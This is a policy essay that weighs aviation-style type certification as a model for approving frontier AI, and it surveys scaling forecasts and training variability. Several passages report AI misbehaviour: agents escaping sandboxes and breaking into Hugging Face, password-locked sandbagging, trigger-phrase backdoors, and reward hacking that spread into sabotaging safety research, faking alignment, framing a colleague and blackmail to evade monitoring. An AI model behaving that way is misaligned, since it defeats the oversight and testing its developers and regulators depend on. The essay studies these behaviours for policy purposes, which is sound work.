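| Design | 1 plan, with three branches: data, reward signals, compute and expected capabilities | 3 sets of weights: what each model can do, and how it behaves under test |
| Production | 1 training process: data checks, control of code changes, records of the run | 1 serving system: version control, checksums, tests that safeguards are working |
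| Unit | 3 trained models: whether each run followed the plan and whether the result is safe | 3 configurations (app, API, internal use): prompts, tools, safeguards and permitted users |
| Total, before customers' changes | 5 | 7 |

These totals depend on some debatable choices. If the regulator treated each course of post-training as its own plan, the plan mapping would also need seven approvals, and every design would have one unit. Under the weights mapping, the regulator might approve the assistant as a new design and the other two variants as amendments, as the FAA has done with new versions of the 737, but it would still have three decisions to make.

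The customers add far more approvals. Each of the 400 fine-tuned models has new weights, so under the weights mapping the customers have made 400 design changes and created 400 new configurations, which brings the total to 807 approvals. The total is almost as high under the plan mapping, at 805. Each fine-tuned model is a new unit, and each also departs from the approved design because Larkspur's plan could not have listed the customers' data.

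To avoid making 800 decisions about one company's coding model, a regulator could approve the fine-tuning service, on condition that Larkspur screens the data, keeps its safeguards in place and runs a fixed set of tests on every result. This would resemble how aviation handles minor changes under the weights mapping. It would be more like a production certificate under the plan mapping, since the regulator would be trusting a process to produce acceptable models.

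Customers who never fine-tune raise a similar problem, but only for the weights mapping. Each one writes its own system prompt and connects its own tools, so by a strict definition an API with 5,000 customers has 5,000 configurations. A regulator could avoid this by approving a range of configurations. The A380's type certificate sets maximum weights for the aircraft and lets the airline decide how to load each flight. Similarly, a regulator could limit the tools and uses allowed on Larkspur's API without inspecting each customer's product.

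Each mapping also misses something the other would catch. Suppose an employee secretly adds examples to the training data that make the assistant behave badly when a particular phrase appears. An audit of the training process might find the tampering, but tests of the finished weights would probably miss it unless someone happened to try the phrase. Now suppose Larkspur gives its research model access to the company's security controls. The plan mapping requires no new approval because the weights have not changed, but under the weights mapping Larkspur would have to apply again because the model is in a new configuration.

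### When a changed model becomes a new one

EU officials have already decided what counts as one model, and their count would be much lower. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins when the large pretraining run starts and includes anything the same company later does to the model, before or after release. Larkspur's three variants would therefore be a single model. The guidelines, which are not binding, take this broad view because developers compress, merge and retrain models in ways that make it hard to say where one ends and another begins.

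A customer becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Larkspur's model that would be 10²⁶ FLOP. A customer that fine-tunes the coding model on 10 million tokens of its own documents uses about

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

or one ten-millionth of the original amount. None of the 400 customers would come anywhere near the limit.

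According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the Commission's earlier working documents applied the one-third test to the original developer as well. Even under the broad definition, a developer whose model poses systemic risk must keep assessing it throughout its lifecycle. But the definition does not tell a regulator which changes need a new review.

The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the model has changed. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that organisations have quickly and materially changed what a model can do by fine-tuning it on fairly small datasets, using far less than a third of the original compute. Aviation classifies a change by its effect on airworthiness, regardless of how much work it took. For example, the low-speed extension of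 MCAS was a small piece of software by the standards of an airliner, but it affected airworthiness.

Even with a better test, aviation's practice of examining only a change and the areas it affects may not work for AI. Under the similar EU rule, a customer that does become a provider has duties only for its own modification, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains. Engineers can usually show that a new galley doesn't affect an aircraft's wing, but fine-tuning can adjust any of a model's weights, so no part of the model's behaviour is clearly unaffected. *Certified Safe* therefore expects a developer that fine-tunes a model during the approval process to repeat a large, representative sample of the tests already done.

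### Where danger begins

The aviation sequence relies on a prototype posing no threat to the public until it flies. It first needs an experimental certificate at that point, and the flight is hard to hide.

A model can do harm much earlier. During post-training, developers often let it run code or operate a computer so they can reward good results, which means it acts on real software before it is finished. It is also worth stealing as soon as it works. *Certified Safe* points out that anyone who obtains the weights has the same model as if they had trained it themselves, and that a thief can take the weights before the developer has used the model at all.

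Testing has its own risks. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) examines a far more serious case from July 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

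Companies also use models internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, and that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Internal models often have access to training infrastructure, safety tests and security controls, and employees may use versions without the usual safeguards. Delaney and colleagues are mainly concerned about sabotage of the company's own AI research, catastrophic misuse by an insider, and theft of the weights, whether by a person or by the model. Larkspur's research model could contribute to all three even with no outside customers.

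Outsiders would have trouble noticing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that governments and the public generally lack even basic information about how companies use models internally. Some duties already apply before release. Under the EU guidelines, Larkspur must estimate its compute before pretraining starts. Since the estimate is 30 times the AI Act's threshold, Larkspur must notify the Commission within two weeks. However, this notification does not give anyone the chance to refuse. California and New York require frontier developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but Delaney and colleagues observe that the state laws set no minimum standard for these plans.

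Under the plan mapping, the regulator would be involved early enough, because it would approve the design before training. But it would have no model to test, only the developer's forecast of what the training run will produce. Under the weights mapping, the regulator would have a model to test, but Larkspur would already have trained the research model and might have been using it for weeks.

Either mapping would therefore need something like aviation's experimental certificate for the period in between. Instead of an assigned test area and a ban on paying passengers, a model would have limits on its network access, its tools and the staff who may use it. The FAA's limits have to start by an aircraft's first flight. An AI regulator would have to choose a checkpoint at which to start them, and the developer may not know that a checkpoint is dangerous until after testing it.

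## Which AI proposals borrow from aviation, and what do they take?

The most detailed plan for approving AI models the way the FAA approves aircraft is *Certified Safe*, published in August 2024 by Cole Salvador, then a Harvard undergraduate. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also pointed to the FAA as a model, but their proposals would give a regulator much less to approve. Congress has not enacted any of these plans.

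### A type certificate for AI models

*Certified Safe* proposes a Federal AI Administration, perhaps inside the Department of Energy. A developer that plans to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must report the plan, which starts the approval process. The threshold comes from a 2023 executive order, since revoked, and no known model had reached it when Salvador wrote. Larkspur, the fictional developer planning a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have to apply.

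Before training a model, the developer needs a Training Authorization. The application describes the architecture, data, timeline and planned uses, and shows that safety and security measures are in place. It also includes checkpoint capability estimates, which forecast how well the model will do on tests at several points during training, with a tolerance range for each. A board of officials and outside experts examines the reasoning behind the forecasts.

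During the training run, the developer tests the checkpoints. If a result falls outside the forecast range, the developer must revise its later forecasts, and the board can demand better security or pause training. The board might do either if a model matched the best existing ones a third of the way through its training and was still improving quickly. The developer has a reason to forecast accurately, because forecasting too high means paying for unnecessary security and forecasting too low risks a pause. But comparing results with forecasts works only if the tests bring out everything a checkpoint can do.

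Aviation has no equivalent of this authorisation. *Certified Safe* adds it mainly because of the risk of theft.

While the model trains, the regulator and the developer agree on a certification basis. Like the FAA's, it combines general requirements with special conditions for novel features. For instance, a model that proved able to browse the web unaided might have to obey website owners' rules on which pages automated programs may visit. The developer also drafts a plan of experiments to show that the model meets each requirement. Doing this paperwork during training saves time, because a large run takes months anyway.

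After training, the developer carries out the experiments. The regulator has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments without saying in advance which ones, and can add its own private tests. If the model passes, the regulator issues two documents. A model deployment card lists the conditions under which the developer may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal. The instructions for continued safety, which copy an FAA requirement for continued airworthiness, call for incident reports, inspections and periodic new tests using the latest methods of drawing out a model's abilities. The certificate does not need regular renewal.

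*Certified Safe* also borrows the term "production certification" for the approval of data centres, but this approval covers protection against theft. It would rate a data centre by the strongest attacker it could keep out, up to the cyber forces of a state. A very secure data centre could still run a training job on the wrong dataset. Inspectors would compare the run with its authorisation, but nobody would approve the developer's own system for preventing such mistakes. The FAA's production certification does cover the manufacturer's system for preventing mistakes.

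### Five difficulties

*Certified Safe* grades the problems its scheme would face and calls five of them "deep", meaning approval would need significant further work to succeed.

One is secret deployment, where a developer could use an uncertified model internally, or get one model approved and then put a different one into service. Researchers have shown that a model can imitate a weaker one until someone enters a password, so a dishonest developer might even show the regulator the right model and still hide its abilities. Volkswagen did something similar with 11 million diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. The company admitted it soon after an employee defied instructions and told regulators, which is one reason *Certified Safe* recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers.

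Two more problems concern the certification basis. Nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements for a frontier model, or how to design experiments that reliably show a model meets each one. These are probably the most serious of the five, because type certification consists largely of checking a design against such a list.

The remaining two are that a fixed compute threshold will gradually stop separating dangerous models from harmless ones, and that the process may slow American developers enough that they lose their lead.

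### How much of aviation's record is due to certificates?

*Certified Safe* supports its choice of the FAA by citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. One passenger died in 2018 after a fan blade broke in an engine, and another died in 2019 when a turboprop overran a runway in Alaska. The count seems to leave out cargo flights, since two UPS pilots died in a crash in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2013.

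The figure is also out of date. On January 29, 2025, an American Eagle regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. In November 2025, a UPS cargo jet lost an engine during takeoff from Louisville and crashed, killing its three crew members and more than ten people on the ground.

Certificates explain only part of this record, because airline safety also depends on pilot training, air traffic control, airline oversight and accident investigation. The helicopter in Washington was on a route that passed just below the approach to a runway, and aircraft certificates don't control where such routes go. The Louisville crash has more to do with certification, because investigators found cracks in the structure that had held the engine to the wing. But that aircraft was more than 30 years old, so the question is mostly how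 well inspections catch metal fatigue.

Counting only deaths on US airlines can also make certification look better than it is. A flaw in the FAA-approved design of the 737 MAX contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, but the US figure excludes them because both airlines were foreign. The US record is still a reason to study the FAA's methods, but it doesn't show that a type certificate alone would make AI similarly safe.

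### Anthropic's version

Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued in June 2026 that frontier models, like airplanes, should have to go through technical testing and auditing, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that falls short. Until then Amodei had mainly supported laws that make developers disclose their safety practices, because it was hard to know in advance which tests would matter. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own voluntary rules. According to Amodei, a fixed list of requirements can easily lead a company to spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on items that matter little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. A certification basis could have the same serious flaw, although the FAA's special conditions exist partly to fill such gaps.

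Anthropic (2026) published the details with the essay, in *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

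Each of these companies would have to start using at least one independent evaluator within six months after the law is enacted. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, question its staff and publish a review. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

*Certified Safe* had argued against leaving this work to private regulators. It said that with only a few projects a year, regulators would face little competition, that they would have no reason to share what they learned, and that the models are too valuable to hand to small firms. Anthropic answers some of these objections by proposing pooled funding and strict security for evaluators, and it would like a government agency to be able to do the work eventually.

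The framework offers several options for blocking a model. An agency could step in if a company had not published the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for any of these remedies and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

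This reverses the FAA's default, which keeps an airliner out of service until the regulator has made its findings. An AI model could go on sale unless someone established a violation. The FAA can also refuse a design because of a danger that no rule covers. Under Anthropic's narrowest option, an agency whose engineers spotted such a danger could not act if the company and its evaluator had both missed it. Developers would also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 24 hours in aviation.

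### The leaked bill and the November principles

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The bill would have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It was also weaker than the June framework, which had suggested exploring licences for evaluators and treated imminent danger as a reason to act faster, not as a requirement for acting.

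Amodei's next proposal was much stricter. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a general pause but outlined a law based on five principles, which the commentator Parekh (2026) summarizes in *AI*. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government testers or licensed private ones would examine the models and could block internal training as well as releases. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with about the same access as employees. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The law would also set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one without matching gains in safety and security.

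The idea of embedded evaluators comes from banking, where supervisors work inside large banks, though the evaluators would also resemble FAA inspectors in a factory. The last principle is closer to a type certificate because it sets a standard that a model must meet before the company can continue.

The table compares the proposals with aviation's three approvals, treating the trained weights as the design and each deployment configuration as the unit. An extra column covers controls on training.

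| Proposal | Before and during training | Design | Production | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Authorisation required | Approval required before deployment | Approval of data centres, for security only | Conditions on the deployment card, but no separate approval for each product |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | No approval | Independent evaluation, with deployment allowed unless the agency or a court intervenes | No approval, but the company certifies each year that it follows its own safety framework | No approval, though the evaluation considers safeguards in use |
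| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Risk assessment, with power to block training | Mandatory testing, with power to block release | No approval, but embedded evaluators can watch the work | Risk assessment before internal use, and a wait before one kind of use |

As reported, the leaked bill has only a weak form of design approval. None of the proposals includes a full production certificate. That may be sensible, since a developer makes few frontier models and a regulator can examine each one instead of relying on the company's quality system. But without a production certificate, the comparison with the FAA is really a comparison with type certification.

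### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a company influences rules or a regulator to its own advantage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledged that Anthropic had been accused of this for supporting regulation. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described Amodei as asking the government to impose "his own proposed regulations" on every frontier company, and reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The suspicion is reasonable because an established company can usually afford compliance more easily than a new rival.

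Anthropic's proposal addresses this with thresholds. A start-up that earned less than $500 million from AI and spent less than $1 billion on research would be exempt, even if it trained a very large model. The cost would therefore fall on Anthropic and its biggest competitors, though a fast-growing rival would have to start paying just as it began to catch up.

Capture can also happen without favourable thresholds. *Certified Safe* notes that approval agencies tend to favour larger, older companies even when nobody lobbies them, because frequent applicants get quicker decisions. It says subsidies for newcomers could easily solve this. That seems optimistic, since a subsidy can pay for the tests but can't give newcomers years of experience with the reviewers. An AI approval agency would also depend on a few developers for much of its technical knowledge, as the FAA depended on Boeing when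 it approved the 737 MAX. Anthropic wants a government agency that can evaluate models itself, which would help if Congress funded it.

### State power

An official who can block a model can also do so for bad reasons. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing security concerns it did not define.

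Anthropic's framework includes safeguards against this kind of problem. The agency could act only on the four listed risks, would have to treat equally capable models alike, and would face fast court review. The Commerce Department issued its order when the United States had no approval law for AI, so arbitrary decisions can happen without one. A law that required the government to state its grounds and defend them before a judge could make such decisions less common.

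These protections reduce safety somewhat. The more tightly a law limits the agency's discretion, the less the agency can do about a danger the drafters did not foresee, and new kinds of danger are more likely with AI than with airliners. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agency act first and require a court to confirm its order within a few weeks. The framework includes a version of this for imminent catastrophes.

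### Internal use

Approval before release does nothing about a model already in use inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also tamper with its successor before anyone outside the company had seen either. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use, and a test of the model cannot reveal those.

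The June framework only partly addresses this. Developers would have to describe internal use in their risk reports, at least for models substantially riskier than the ones they sell, and evaluators could examine the most capable models. But the reports are due every six months, and a company can train a model and use it for months in that time. It is also unclear whether the ban on deploying further models covers use by the company's own staff.

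*Certified Safe* and the November principles would both involve the government earlier. *Certified Safe* requires a certificate even for internal deployment, but violations would be hard to detect, and the proposal relies heavily on whistleblowers. Embedded evaluators could notice an unapproved model much sooner, as long as the company does not control which systems they can see.

### Large samples and known dangers

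Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell raised a broader doubt in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). According to *Certified Safe*, they argue that approval regulation suits products with large samples and well-defined risks, conditions that AI does not meet. Drug regulators can draw on trials with thousands of patients and a century of records of what drugs do to people, but an AI regulator has no comparable history and so may set standards that assume future harms will be no worse than past ones. Carpenter and Ezell also worry that developers could falsify results and that there could be too many firms to supervise.

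The main obstacle is that nobody knows how well a model's test answers represent what it will do in real use. Sample size matters less, since an evaluator can quickly collect a million answers from one model. Engineering data on an aircraft's design and parts can make up for what tests cannot show, but AI models do not come with that kind of data.

*Certified Safe* replies that a regulator might manage without precise probabilities by requiring developers to reduce each risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It also borrows Carpenter and Ezell's own argument for approval, that a drug company has a strong reason to behave well in front of the regulator because its profits depend on future approvals. The same should hold for AI developers, because their models go out of date quickly. The incentive is weaker in aviation, where an approved design can sell for decades, which may help explain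 why Boeing was willing to mislead the FAA over the MAX.

### Speed

A new aircraft type can take five to nine years to certify. According to *Certified Safe*, AI developers in 2024 released a new generation of models every one to two years. The pace has since increased. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A model that spent three years in certification would be obsolete by the time it was approved.

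However, the comparison exaggerates the problem, because those years include much of the work of designing and building the aircraft, as well as testing it. Most experiments on an AI model also take far less time than a flight-test programme, and evaluators can test many copies at once. Regulators can also get faster with practice. As evidence, *Certified Safe* cites the FDA's median review time for new drugs, which fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. The fees that drug companies began paying for reviewers in the 1990s probably helped too.

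Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is at most about a twentieth of the shortest time needed to certify a new aircraft type. Unlike certification, it would delay only the use of a new model to improve its successor, and the company could sell the model in the meantime if it had passed its other tests. If frontier models arrived every four months, a 90-day wait would take up three quarters of the interval, which would be a real constraint on companies that use each model to build the next.

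Anthropic has begun with 14 days for its own models, during which its staff may still use a new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the delay could grow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it absurdly short and assumes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Anthropic's models would follow once AI begins to improve itself. On that assumption, the total delay would be

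6 × 14 = 84 days.

Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to roughly 12 to 18 months. That is enough time for some useful safety research, but only if each wait delays the next model and competitors wait as well.

How much a regulator could learn in 90 days depends on its methods. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them. More time with a model does not solve this if evaluators don't know what to look for, which is an argument for having them inside the company before the 90 days begin.

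### Staff and thresholds

The FAA's aircraft certification service has more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists. An AI regulator would have trouble hiring on that scale. *Certified Safe* cites surveys in which about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates worked in government, compared with 9 percent of all PhD holders. It suggests charging developers fees, as the FDA does to fund more than half of its budget for medical product safety. It also suggests using academic consultants and having trusted companies run automated tests. Such testing would delegate some of the regulator's work, and the FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that the regulator would still need enough experts of its own to know which results to question.

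The main reason to think a small agency could cope is that few companies can afford a frontier model. A compute threshold will not keep the number low for long. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that the cost of matching a model at its 10²⁶ threshold would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. Part of the fall comes from better algorithms, which halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Between August 2024 and December 2026, a period of 28 months, that rate would have reduced the requirement to

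10²⁶ ÷ 2^(28/8) ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is below even Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵. If the regulator lowers its threshold to keep up, it will have many more models to examine, and if it doesn't, dangerous models will escape review. *Certified Safe* suggests tiers, with only a reporting duty for smaller models and full certification for the largest. Anthropic's revenue and spending tests keep the workload manageable, but they exempt a small company with a cheap and dangerous model, and the framework accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually have to replace the one based on compute.

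Congress may soon have to choose among these designs. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders, whose party takes control of both chambers in January 2027, have joined calls for an AI bill, though the White House may resist one.

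## Can approving a training plan vouch for the model it produces?

*Certified Safe* would require developers to get permission before training a large model and to forecast what its checkpoints will be able to do. A board could judge such an application sensibly only if a training plan is good evidence about the finished model. Developers can forecast a model's loss very accurately and some of its capabilities fairly well. They find it much harder to forecast its tendencies, such as whether it admits mistakes or cheats on tests.

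### Loss

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. The higher the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, the lower the loss. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described forecasting GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, without using any results from that run. Its engineers trained smaller models by the same method, some with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted a curve known as a scaling law:

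L(C) = aCᵇ + c.

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are numbers chosen to fit the small runs. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The last term, c, is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. The forecast of GPT-4's loss was very close.

Suppose that before its run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Larkspur finds that b is −0.15 and c is 1.7. Each hundredfold increase in compute then halves the part of the loss above 1.7, because 100^(−0.15) is about 0.5. If a pilot run with 3 × 10²² FLOP ends with a loss of 2.5, the full run uses 10,000 times more compute and should reach

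1.7 + (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.9.

More recent work supports this kind of forecast. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) took 245 training runs from an earlier study, fitted curves to the 221 models with up to 4 billion weights, and used the curves to predict the losses of larger ones. A standard power law was off by 1.34 percent on average, and a more flexible formula by 0.79 percent.

However, the forecast depends on the quality of the pilot runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of hyperparameters, which are settings such as how far each training step moves the weights. They fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on one with 268 million. They could not estimate a reliable curve when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. With 64 combinations the curve was rough, and with 256 it was accurate.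 A regulator would therefore need to see both the developer's curve and how thoroughly it had tuned the pilot models.

Even experts have misjudged how much data a model of a given size needs. The two most influential early studies of scaling disagreed about whether developers should increase model size much faster than the amount of data. As a result, developers trained several early language models on too little data.

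### Capabilities

The loss alone is of little use to a regulator, because a loss of 1.9 doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a virus. Developers therefore try to predict test scores from the loss.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed low until they suddenly shot up. The sudden rise is the most worrying pattern for safety, because every pilot model could fail at a dangerous task that the full-sized model can do.

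The details of a test also affect how predictable its scores are. Scores on a set of common-sense questions followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other differences. These results come from fairly small models, and the researchers accept that better measurement methods might make more tasks predictable.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces part of the problem to how models divide probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 40 percent. If it divides the rest evenly, each wrong answer gets 20 percent and the model is marked correct, but if one wrong answer gets 45 percent, the model is marked incorrect. To predict the score, a developer has to forecast the probabilities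 of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

The 2026 study by Lourie and colleagues relies on an earlier finding that models with the same pretraining data and the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. A regulator could therefore learn a lot about a planned model from an existing one with the same data and loss. But developers usually train a frontier model to reach a lower loss than any earlier model, and they often change the data too.

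A safety regulator may also accept an upper limit on a model's capabilities instead of an exact forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used about 7,000 model checkpoints to estimate the scores that only the best models reached with a given amount of pretraining compute. It fitted these limits to older models and checked them against newer ones. On four of six tasks, the share of new models within the limit differed from the expected share by less than 2 percentage points. In mathematical reasoning, though, newer models kept exceeding the old limit. A regulator could use such limits to decide how much security a training run needs, but it would not know in advance whether the limit for a dangerous skill would stay stable, as it did on the four tasks, or keep being exceeded, as it was in mathematics.

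### Repeating the same run

Approving a training plan makes most sense if the plan produces much the same model each time, but it may not. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a training procedure can be underspecified, which means it can produce models that do equally well on the developer's test but differ in other ways that matter.

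Researchers can look for this by repeating a run and changing only the random seed, a number that determines things like the starting weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both at the largest size, and their loss had spiked during training.

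The models agreed less on individual questions. The researchers used a measure called Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On two science tests, it ended at about 0.5. If models spread their answers evenly over four options, they agree by chance 25 percent of the time, so a kappa of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to

25 + (0.5 × 75) = 62.5 percent

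of the questions. Similar averages can therefore hide many differences. Larkspur's planned model is about 1,200 times larger than the largest in this study, so the results are only weak evidence about how much frontier pretraining runs vary.

The variation can be far greater in post-training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on an arithmetic puzzle in which it had to combine four numbers to reach a target. The model had already learned to report when it failed. The researchers then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions but not honest reports of failure, and repeated this stage 20 times.

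The models each solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent. Ten models admitted failure more often than the starting model and ten less often, and their average was close to the starting model's rate. A developer could have predicted that average almost perfectly and still been badly wrong about the model it released.

Even fixing the seed did not make the results consistent. Feng and colleagues kept the seed and data the same but changed how the computer split each batch of work, and the rate of admitting failure ranged from 19 to 85 percent across six versions. The split matters because it changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and rounding along the way can make the total slightly different. When they also kept the split the same, they got an identical model all five times. A plan could specify the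 hardware and software in enough detail to make a run repeatable, but no one would know from the plan how the first run would turn out.

Other experiments found less variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned each model with five seeds, and in the most extreme case a model's score for harmful behaviour was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports fairly small differences in models' political preferences across three seeds. The training data in that experiment was chosen to push the models towards one party or the other, which probably made the results more consistent.

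Feng and colleagues found direct evidence for this explanation. They trained a model to say "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to say it, and after reinforcement learning, use of the phrase varied from 0 to 90 percent between runs. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly. A plan therefore seems to give better evidence about behaviour it explicitly trains than about behaviour it leaves open. The puzzles were artificial, and smaller experiments with two other model families did not show the same wide variation in admitting failure. This instability is therefore a risk to check for, but it won't necessarily appear in every model.

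### When training rewards cheating

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for instance by making a program exit before the tests can run. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned to do this in coding exercises from the company's real training. The researchers first told the models about the tricks, either in the prompt or through invented documents. Once the models had learned to cheat, they also did things no exercise had taught them, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' goals.

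The researchers then added a sentence to the training prompts saying that reward hacking was acceptable. The models still cheated on the exercises, but they did not develop the wider misbehaviour. This method, known as inoculation prompting, seems to work because a model can learn to cheat when it is allowed to without becoming one that cheats when told not to. A board reviewing the training plan could easily have objected to the added sentence, even though it made the resulting models safer.

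Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both findings in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so the model had to cheat to pass. They then gave it chances to misbehave elsewhere, such as by framing a colleague or blackmailing someone to prevent closer monitoring. Across five runs, the models that had learned to cheat had overall misalignment scores of 0.25 to 0.36. Adding the extra sentence to the training prompts brought the scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

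Jose and Stastny also tried to deliver the same message earlier in training. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws, and trained the model on them before the coding exercises. In interviews, the model's answers then favored reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher, at 0.37 to 0.55. A regulator that had tested the model between the two stages would have had good reason to expect lower scores.

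Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), a team at the UK AI Security Institute, got less consistent results with other open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Most of the models learned to cheat, but their wider misbehaviour varied. One model framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials in one run and 39 percent in another run with a different seed. Inoculation prompting brought no clear benefit, although the team tested each wording in only one run and used a training penalty that may have reduced misbehaviour anyway.

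Choosing the right sentence in advance may also be hard. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues found in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that prompts which drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection, but the relationship was noisy. Some prompts also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Developers have to know which bad behaviour to expect before they can write a prompt for it.

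### How earlier stages change later ones

The effect of a training stage on a model's tendencies can depend on earlier stages. This makes a plan harder for a board to review, because it can't always assess each stage separately. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of a model that had seen different data at the end of pretraining. The version trained on safety-related data at first refused slightly fewer requests than the version trained on web text, but it refused more than the other version after both received the same later training on preferred answers.

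Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, similarly found that identical fine-tuning could give models different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports an experiment in which such documents had little lasting effect. One model was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through the same reasoning training. They had similar capabilities, and their average scores for good behaviour as agents did not differ significantly. On some tests, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour.

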